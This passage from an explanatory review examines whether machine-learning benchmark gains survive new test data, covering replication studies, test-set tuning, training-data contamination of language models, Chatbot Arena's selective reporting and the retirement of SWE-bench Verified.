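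Heavy use of one test can also expose its faults. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy because researchers need to establish whether a benchmark measures what they think it does. Graham and colleagues, for instance, could measure the effect of translationese only because dozens of systems had translated the same WMT sentences.

These are good reasons to have a common test, but they don't require researchers to use only one. Müller accepts that people may want to use an old test set for comparison, but asks "why only on this testset?" Retraining a system on ten times as much data is expensive, so cost is a better excuse for relying on old training data than on old test sentences.

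Defenders of common tests can point to methods that succeeded far beyond the test that made them famous. Back-translation set a record on newstest2014, and professional translators also preferred its output for German to English and in both directions between English and Russian. The Transformer became known for its results on newstest2014, and its design was later used in the language model BERT and, for images, in the Vision Transformer. Dehghani and colleagues cite all three among the examples of the "incredible progress" they credit to shared benchmarks.

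Dehghani and colleagues' SuperGLUE results also support the Transformer. The ordinary version ranked in the top five in 10 of the 11 task selections they list, while two designs based on convolutions, an older technique, never did. But later language benchmarks are not entirely independent evidence. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers. They think other equally reasonable tasks might have led researchers to develop convolutional language models instead. The Transformer's success with images is harder to explain this way, since classifying a photograph involves no such comparison.

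The Transformer's record is good evidence that a large gain on a narrow test can reflect a general improvement, but it is weaker evidence about the much smaller gains that most later papers reported, such as the Evolved Transformer's. People also remember the Transformer because it spread, and nobody has counted the methods that did well on newstest2014 and failed elsewhere. Methods that did poorly on newstest2014 but would have done well elsewhere are even harder to count, because researchers had little reason to try them on anything else.

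## Do gains on an old test set hold on new data?

The Transformer's later success shows that one large gain was real, but it does not show whether a field's gains on an old test set are generally real. To find out, researchers have to score many of the field's models, early and late, on new data. Since 2019, several groups have done this for photographs, handwriting, reading comprehension and the recognition of names. Most models scored lower on the new examples, some by more than ten points. The models' ranking usually changed much less than their scores.

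### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10's images came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so the group drew 2,000 more from there, and two of its members stood in for the students who had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers looked at 48 photographs at a time and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The group then chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, trying to match how often workers selected photographs from the old test set.

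The tested models came from about a decade of research, and all of them did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ImageNet drops are too large to be explained by sampling error, which is at most about one point either way with 10,000 photographs.

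The rankings hardly changed. ImageNet's leading model fell to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them, and both scored 72.2% on the new photographs. A straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

According to the first formula, a CIFAR-10 model that scored 90% on the old test set would score about 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% would score about 87.9%. The better model's lead grows from 5 points to almost 8.5. On ImageNet, a lead of 5 points grows to about 5.6. Leads grow because both slopes are above 1. If later models had overfit more to the old test set, their leads should have shrunk on the new one.

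However, a slope above 1 does not rule out a smaller amount of overfitting, because harder examples can widen the gaps between models by themselves. Suppose a new test set doubles every model's error rate. An early model with 90% population accuracy would score 80%, and a later model with 95% would score 90%, so the slope would be 2. Now suppose that one of the later model's 95 points came from tuning on the old test set, so its population accuracy was 94%. It would then score 88% on the new test set, and the slope would still be 1.6, even though a fifth of its lead on the old test set was false.

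Recht and colleagues write that researchers would probably need new examples from exactly the same source to detect score inflation that affected every model equally. A benchmark's creators could provide these by randomly splitting their test examples and withholding one half for several years, but Recht's group knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Why the new ImageNet photographs were harder

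The group had built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of photographs, all with correct labels. Models scored 11.8 points lower on average on the version designed to match the old test set than on the old test set itself. They scored 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers had selected most often. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed scores by about 14 points.

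Workers selected the photographs in the matched version 73% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the old test set. By this measure the new photographs were no harder, so the 11.8-point drop was hard to explain. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to chance errors in the matching.

They explain the problem with coins. Suppose there is a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. Someone who wants fair coins that match the trick coins flips each coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will pass, but it will still land heads only half the time from then on. Similarly, a photograph that nine of ten workers selected may be one that only seven in ten would usually select. Such photographs were more common in the unsorted pool from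 Flickr than in ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most doubtful images.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers to judge each photograph again. Workers selected the old photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new ones were harder to recognise after all. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because the group screened its workers more carefully. The original data also suggest that noisy measurements contributed to the drop in accuracy. When the group redid the matching with five judgments per photograph instead of ten, which added noise, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

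They then estimated how models would have scored if the matching had worked. Reweighting the new photographs by the 40 judgments reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 judgments contain some chance error, and allowing for it with a statistical model reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

This correction greatly reduces the plausible inflation common to all models, probably to a few points at most, unless the new photographs are easier in some other respect. The remaining drop may have other causes. But the correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which in this analysis falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models kept their leads on the new photographs but did not clearly extend them, and those leads may even have shrunk slightly.

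### Comparisons that keep the source the same

Unlike ImageNet, MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close to having a hidden portion of its test set. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered them from the original scans. They worked out how the creators had cropped, shrunk and centred each digit by adjusting their own program until its output matched the published training images almost exactly.

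They then compared models' error rates on the familiar digits and the recovered ones:

| Model | Error on the old 10,000 digits | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s design | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
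| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All seven models made more errors on the recovered digits. Their error rates rose by at most 0.41 percentage points, though VGG-11's relative increase was more than two fifths. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use of a test set affects absolute scores, but far less than people had feared. Part of the increase may be luck. Models tend to fail on the same examples, as Mania and colleagues found for ImageNet, so if the 10,000 old test digits happened to be slightly easy, all seven models would have lower error rates on them. The two sets also differ slightly in origin, because only 48 people wrote nearly half of the old test digits.

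The ranking survived almost intact. In the table, only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 change places, and they had differed by four digits out of 10,000.

Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason why rankings should remain reliable longer than absolute scores. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first fails on 40 digits that the second gets right, and the reverse happens on 10. The difference is 30 errors, while chance would typically produce a difference of about √(40 + 10), or 7. The result would remain significant at 95% confidence even if it were one of 4,545 comparisons planned in advance. For absolute error rates, just 50 experiments widen the first model's range to 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes the second model's 1.7%. The calculation does not cover models that researchers developed in response to earlier scores, but it shows how much more reuse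 comparisons can withstand than absolute scores.

Kaggle competitions allow a similar check on a larger scale, because the division between public and private examples is usually random. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions that measured accuracy, the average public score was within about 2 points of the average private score, and it was lower about as often as it was higher.

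Overfitting should be worst among the leading submissions, because their entrants had adapted them most to the public scores. Roelofs and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top tenth of submissions in the four competitions with the most submissions. Public scores were about one point too high in a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy, too low by a similar amount in a speech recognition contest, and about right in the other two.

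The group did find traces of overfitting with a more sensitive test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the examples would produce a gap between its two scores as wide as the one from Kaggle's division. Wide gaps were more common than expected by chance in most of the four competitions. They were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first attempts, as overfitting would produce. But with test sets of around 200,000 examples, even a tiny difference counts as statistically significant.

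In the five exceptions, the public score was too high by more than 2 points on average. One competition, on detecting surfaces with a robot, did not split its examples at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of only 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. But overfitting should in theory be greatest with a public set as small as 90 examples, and they tentatively recommend test sets of at least 10,000.

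They chose not to study rankings because changes in rank would be poor evidence of overfitting. When hundreds of contestants have nearly equal scores, sampling error alone can move them many places. The competitions were also short-lived compared with a benchmark like ImageNet, which researchers had used for years.

### New text for old language tests

Developers had competed intensely for several years on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test from 2016. Models read a Wikipedia paragraph and mark the words that answer a question. Their F1 score gives partial credit when the marked words overlap with a reference answer. The organisers kept the test set hidden and required developers to upload working programs. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) could therefore run more than 100 old submissions, unchanged, on new questions.

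For their main comparison, they took the June 2016 versions of 48 new articles from the list SQuAD's creators had used. They hired workers to write 7,938 questions and answers under nearly the same instructions as SQuAD's. F1 scores on the new questions differed from those on the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, a much smaller change than on ImageNet.

Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting, although the slope of 0.92 might suggest a mild amount if taken alone. XLNet, the leading model, lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker model called BiDAF lost 0.7. But members of the research group also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average fell by 2.7 points too, from 95.1 to 92.4. They had not been tuned on the old questions, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for their drop. More likely, the new questions or reference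 answers are slightly less clear, which would lower the best models' scores most.

XLNet stayed first, and most of the other models the paper highlights moved by three places or fewer. One fell from 62nd to 71st, in a part of the ranking where neighbouring models' scores differed by only about a quarter of a point.

SQuAD also has a public development set, which serves as its validation set. Developers had used it heavily, but nearly all the models scored about as well on it as on the hidden test set. The comparison exposed three exceptions, all models that developers had trained on the development questions.

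Changing the source of the text lowered models' scores far more than years of test reuse did. Models lost an average of 3.8 points on questions about New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while people lost 3 points at most. XLNet fell from first place to fifth on the Amazon reviews.

The age of the text can matter just as much. CoNLL-2003 tests how well models find the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, and its test articles are from December 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) collected Reuters articles from the same days in December 2020, labelled the names by hand, and scored more than 20 models trained on the old data. To check their labelling, they relabelled articles from the old test set without relying on the published labels, and reached an F1 of 95.5 against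 those labels.

The slope was 2.73, so models that did better on the old test set had much larger leads on the new one. Some recent models scored about 1% higher on news from 2020 than on the old test set, while one older network lost 20% of its score. These differences changed the ranking more than in the other studies. One version of the language model T5 rose eleven places, and a system called Stanza fell eight.

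Liu and Ritter attribute most of the losses to the age of the text the models were trained on before CoNLL-2003. For example, a component called ELMo had been trained mainly on news from 2007 to 2011, and a model that used it lost 5.7% of its score on the 2020 articles. When Liu and Ritter retrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019, the loss fell to 1.4%.

They also tested for overfitting by dividing the original CoNLL-2003 articles into new training, validation and test sets. Most models scored slightly higher on the new test set than on the old one, so there was no sign that reuse had inflated the old scores. This evidence is limited, because researchers had already used those articles for training, validation or testing, and the group had the resources to try only one new division. Whatever the cause, the models' ranking on news from 1996 poorly predicted their ranking on news from 2020.

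### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The studies described so far examined finished models, without a record of how often developers had consulted the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of test-tuning under controlled conditions. Test-tuning means choosing training settings, such as how fast a model learns, by the model's score on the test set. Textbooks forbid it, but the group found it in the papers or code of several well-known models, including BERT. Some benchmarks withhold their official test answers, so researchers choose settings and report results on the same public examples.

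The group trained 36,000 models on five tasks. These were CIFAR-10, a simplified digit task called MNIST-1D, and three small language tasks from the GLUE collection. For each task they took eight model designs and repeated the following steps 30 times per design:

1. They drew new training, validation and test sets at random from the available examples.
2. They trained 30 models, each with randomly chosen settings.
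3. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

The difference in the last step is the inflation from test-tuning. For each task, the table gives the lowest and highest average among the eight designs.

| Task | Inflation from test-tuning | Designs that overtake a rival if only they are test-tuned | Pairs that swap if all are test-tuned |
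|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 5 of 8 | 0 |

Tuning on the test set inflated scores least on CIFAR-10, which had 60,000 examples to divide, and most on RTE, which had 2,767. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and task, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. In at least 40% of runs on the two image tasks, the same model scored best on both the validation and test sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing in those runs.

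Tuning on the test set changed rankings more when only one design was tuned that way. When the group test-tuned all eight designs, the best one stayed the same on every task. Only two neighbouring pairs changed places, and their validation-tuned scores had differed by just 0.30 and 0.14 points. But when the group test-tuned one design and compared it with rivals tuned on the validation set, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. A leaderboard that mixes the two kinds of score therefore favours whoever tuned on the test set, and readers often can't tell which scores those are.

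These rankings use averages over 30 runs, but a published score may come from a single run. Within single runs, test-tuning all the designs reordered between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average. Ordinary variation between runs, without any test-tuning, reordered more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues collected. Apart from random variation, the test-tuned models did no better than the others on these images. Their small advantage had been specific to the images used for tuning.

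The experiment tested only random search, which chooses each combination of settings without using earlier scores. The group acknowledges that search methods that learn from earlier results might overfit more. Years of research in which each choice responds to earlier scores could also inflate scores more than one round of picking the best of 30.

*Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021) set up public leaderboards for 22 drug-research datasets on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a molecule, and on whether the molecule is toxic. In a 2026 audit of these leaderboards, cited by Fregonara and colleagues, Koleiev and colleagues showed that a single model deliberately tuned on the test data could climb into the top ranks. Small test sets probably make this easier. The liver injury dataset has 475 molecules, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations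 for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026), and the standard split leaves only about 95 of them for testing.

### Did the gains on newstest2014 carry over?

None of these studies scored translation systems, so they provide only indirect evidence about newstest2014. Most of the rise from about 21 to more than 28 BLEU points was probably real, because large gains held up on new data from similar sources in every field researchers checked. Back-translation, which produced one later gain, did well with human judges on a new test set at WMT 2018, which suggests that gain was real too.

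The same studies are less reassuring about gains of a few tenths of a point, which are typical of later work on newstest2014. Models with nearly equal scores did change places on new photographs, digits and questions. Newstest2014 also has only 3,003 sentences, well below the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest for tests scored by accuracy, although a translated sentence provides more information than a single right or wrong answer. Finally, some groups may have tuned on newstest2014 while others, such as So and colleagues, used the 2013 set. In the test-tuning experiment, this mixture distorted rankings the most.

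Later WMT test sets can show whether a system still does well on other news, but they cannot isolate adaptive overfitting. Their topics and names are more recent, which may change how systems rank, as happened on CoNLL-2003. Since 2019 they have also excluded source sentences that were themselves translations. If a system lost its lead on the 2020 set, overfitting would be only one possible reason.

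A study that isolated overfitting would need a new test set built as much like newstest2014 as possible. Researchers would collect other articles from the same news sites and period, half in English and half in German, and hire professional translators to work under the original instructions. The new set should be several times larger than the old one, because the later gains are small and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many sentences.

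The researchers would then need a few dozen working systems from 2014 to 2021, all trained on the same 4.5 million sentence pairs. They would have to leave out systems trained on web text, because that text might include the articles. Every system would translate both test sets, and the researchers would score all the output with the same SacreBLEU settings, separating text originally written in English from text originally written in German.

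Suppose the systems from 2018 onwards beat the 2017 Transformer by an average of 1.0 BLEU point on newstest2014. A gain of about 1.0 on the replicated set would show no sign of growing overfitting. If the gain were only 0.4, the missing 0.6 points might be inflation, or the new sentences might simply produce smaller differences between systems. Adaptive overfitting would be the more likely cause if gains from before 2017 kept their full size on the replicated set while the later ones shrank.

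The researchers could use the method of Fregonara and colleagues to look for inflation that affects early and late systems alike. They would train each design many times with different settings, pick one version by its score on newstest2013 and another by its score on newstest2014, and compare the two on the replicated set. If the second version's advantage on newstest2014 disappeared on the replicated set, the size of that advantage would show how much one round of tuning on the test set adds to a BLEU score. Saved translations of the old test set would not be enough for any of this, because the systems have to translate new sentences.

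## Do the reassuring results carry over to language models?

Most of the evidence that gains hold up on new data comes from models with known and limited training data. An ImageNet model learned from ImageNet's training photographs, and most systems tested on newstest2014 learned from sentence pairs that WMT supplied. Developers train language models, by contrast, on much of the public web, which may include the test. They also tune one model to many benchmarks at once, and a high rank can bring them customers and investment. When researchers wrote new questions for a popular arithmetic test, some language models scored up to 8 points lower on them, but the leading models scored almost as well as before.

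### What is different about language models

People copy published benchmarks into code repositories, forum posts and other datasets, so a developer who leaves out the original file may still train on its questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the contamination rates that developers have reported. In 2020, GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as possibly in the training data. Llama 2's developers found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. These rates depend on what counts as a match, and a flagged example has not necessarily raised any model's score.

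Developers search their training data for test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A check like this covers the tasks that one team added, but not all the data used earlier in the model's training.

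The number of benchmarks in that check also indicates how many tests developers now follow. Allouah and Duchi showed that scores on many tasks give developers more to exploit than a single average does. Developers can also report selectively, by scoring several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Selective reporting overlaps with adaptive overfitting, because a developer who releases the best of ten versions has chosen a model by its test score. It could therefore also explain why a score falls on new data.

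### New problems for a school arithmetic test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test set built to replicate GSM8k, a collection of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers showed each writer three GSM8k problems and asked for new ones with a similar number of solution steps, written without language models. Reviewers checked the problems, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed. The researchers then dropped 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

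GSM1k's creators also checked that its problems were no harder than GSM8k's. In one check, 19 people tried to pick out the GSM1k problem from sets that also contained four GSM8k problems. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In another, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small difference between the two sets, but a drop of several points in a model's score probably has another cause.

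The table gives the results for some of the model families they tested. A minus sign means a model did worse on the new problems.

| Model family | Models tested | Change from GSM8k to GSM1k, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | −6.4 to −3.4 |
| Phi | 6 | −6.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | −6.2 to −1.1 |
| Gemma | 4 | −4.3 to +0.1 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −3.5 to +0.1 |
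| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.6 to +3.8 |

For most of these models, the standard error of the difference is 1 to 2 points, so many of the small changes could be due to chance. The pattern within the Phi and Mistral families is more convincing, because nearly every model in them lost accuracy. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a drop of up to 13% from this study, but the maximum in the final version is 8 points.

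Larger models generally lost less. The two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) lost 5.4 and 6.2 points, while the two with 70 billion lost 1.1 and 1.4. Mistral Large did equally well on both sets, but the smaller Mistral models did not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for its largest model only. They think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones. Memorisation can also add less to the score of a model that would get 90% of the problems right anyway.

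Contamination explains only part of the drops. A model trained on the GSM8k test problems should assign a higher probability to their wording. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned higher probability to the test problems tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the relationship was weak, with Kendall's *τ* of 0.29. One model, Math-Shepherd, lost 7.2 points even though it assigned the old problems a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or picked the version of their model that scored best on benchmarks. Picking a version this way would be adaptive overfitting, but they could not measure how much it contributed.

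These tests ended in July 2024, when GPT-4o already scored 93% on both sets. GSM8k is of little use for measuring stronger models released since then, partly because some of its answers are wrong. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of 5%, so a model that scores well above 95% may be giving some of the same wrong answers.

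### Translation tests placed in the training data

Researchers rarely know which test items a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot easily measure how much contamination affects its score. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) got around this by contaminating models on purpose. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (word pieces) of public text in several languages. Before training, they searched this text for the translation test items they planned to use. They found about 10% of the items and removed them from the tests.

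They then copied each model partway through training and continued training the copies on the same data, replacing a small part of it with test items from WMT 2023. They compared each copy with the uncontaminated model on those items, which covered ten translation directions. For five of those directions, they also tested the models on WMT 2024, which they had kept out of the training data.

When the training data contained each test sentence next to its reference translation, in the test's format, BLEU rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. For comparison, the best published score on newstest2014 rose by about 8 points between 2014 and 2017. Some of the increase could have reflected better translation, since professional translations are good training material. But the average gain on the contaminated tests was up to 26 points larger than the gain on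 WMT 2024, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new sentences.

Kocyigit and colleagues also varied when and how often the items appeared:

- Items inserted early in training caused the largest immediate jump, but much of it faded. In one German-to-English run with 100 copies of each item, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps.
- Items inserted late caused a smaller jump but left more inflation at the end.
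- Items spread through training left the most. This is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their training data.
- More copies generally meant more inflation, although a single copy was enough to affect the larger model.

Training on the source sentences alone, or the reference translations alone, had little consistent effect on scores. Training on both as separate texts inflated scores less than matched pairs did, but more than references alone. Contamination also did not raise scores for languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data. From Yoruba to English, the larger model scored 1.3 BLEU with 100 copies of the test items in its training data and 1.4 without contamination.

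The experiment isolates contamination, because nobody chose a model by its score. It used only one ordering of the data and one starting point for each model size, so the results for individual languages are uncertain. The effect may also not keep growing in models above 8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't measure how often developers contaminate their models by accident. But the test sentences and reference translations in newstest2014 have been public since 2014, so a language model may have trained on them, and the experiment is a good reason not to compare such a model's score on that test with the original Transformer's.

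### Practising for the test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without training on any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it "training on the test task" when developers use knowledge of the tests during training, for example by adding many multiple-choice exercises to the training data. They do not consider this cheating, but it can make comparisons between models misleading.

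Suppose two models have learned the same amount about history and law. The first was trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions and scores 62% on MMLU. The second was trained on few and scores 54%, partly because it often fails to answer with one of the four letters. If both are then trained on the same practice questions and score 63%, the first model's lead came from familiarity with the format, though a reader would have taken it for greater knowledge.

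Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this adjustment by giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. Newer models appear to reach higher MMLU accuracy than older ones for the same computing power, but after the adjustment, old and new models follow the same trend. The newer models' apparent efficiency on this test may therefore have come from more relevant practice rather than from better ways of learning in general.

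A replicated test set would not detect that a model had been trained on the kind of problem being tested. A model trained on school arithmetic will also do better on new school arithmetic problems, so its GSM8k score can be a good estimate of its population accuracy. The leading models' scores barely drop on GSM1k, which shows that they can solve such problems, but not that they are better at mathematics in general than a model with less of this training.

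### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, does not use a fixed test set. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the difference between two scores to the chance that one model wins:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

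A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4%. Fresh questions make it harder to memorise the test, but developers can still choose which scores to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and made only one public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Picking the highest scorer inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

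The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such results depend on the size of the differences assumed between versions. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

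Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not really differ. That is correct, but it means a company allowed to publish only the higher score could gain four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that difference may reflect quality.

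LMArena argues that helping companies find the version people prefer is a good thing, and that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. The new votes are an advantage over a fixed test set such as newstest2014, where no later data would correct a lucky score. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, another 3,000 would bring the combined error down to about 5.5 points. But a company gets most of its publicity at launch, before many of the new votes have arrived. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena said it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

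New votes cannot help if the model on the leaderboard is not the one people can use. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, which surprised users who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released.

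Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's colleagues worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also denies that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer test several versions.

Private testing also gives companies users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on data with different shares of Arena conversations. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, and the version trained on 70% Arena conversations won 49.9%. The added conversations improved performance on other tasks only a little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not apply to the Arena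 itself, but the experiment is still a clear example of training on the test task.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that the benchmark's creators started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects and kept 2,294. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its solution satisfies automated tests that it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and selected 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

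In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. A further 5.1% had other faults.

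Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. They amount to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that solved all the others would score about 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Further gains would increasingly depend on guessing or remembering what the faulty tests require.

Models showed signs of remembering the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned an option that the hidden tests required and that the programmers had added in a later release of the software. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description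 for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number.

This is strong evidence of contamination, since a model is unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word. The questioner had access to the answers, but OpenAI checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, or test for adaptive overfitting. The two faults it found also reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized a function's name can pass a test that rejects a correct solution from a model that has not. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

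OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Jiang and colleagues, in a version of their survey that covers papers up to May 2026, describe SWE-bench Pro as challenging and report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 solve 80.3% of its tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February, from an older model, was similar. Memorised answers to the old benchmark cannot explain the score on SWE-bench Pro, so much of the progress in programming must be real. Contamination may still have raised that score, because part of SWE-bench Pro is public and Claude Fable 5 came out after it.

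### Do rankings and gains survive?

Rankings among high-scoring models mostly held up in Zhang and colleagues' results. Fifteen of the models they tested scored above 80% on GSM8k, which makes 105 pairs. On GSM1k, 95 of those pairs kept their order, nine reversed and one tied. Most of the reversals involved models whose GSM8k scores were close. In the largest, Math-Shepherd led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8k but trailed it by 7.0 on GSM1k. GSM8k scores could therefore be badly misleading about a model that developers had trained specifically for this kind of problem.

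Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k but still solved half of them. It did almost as well as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

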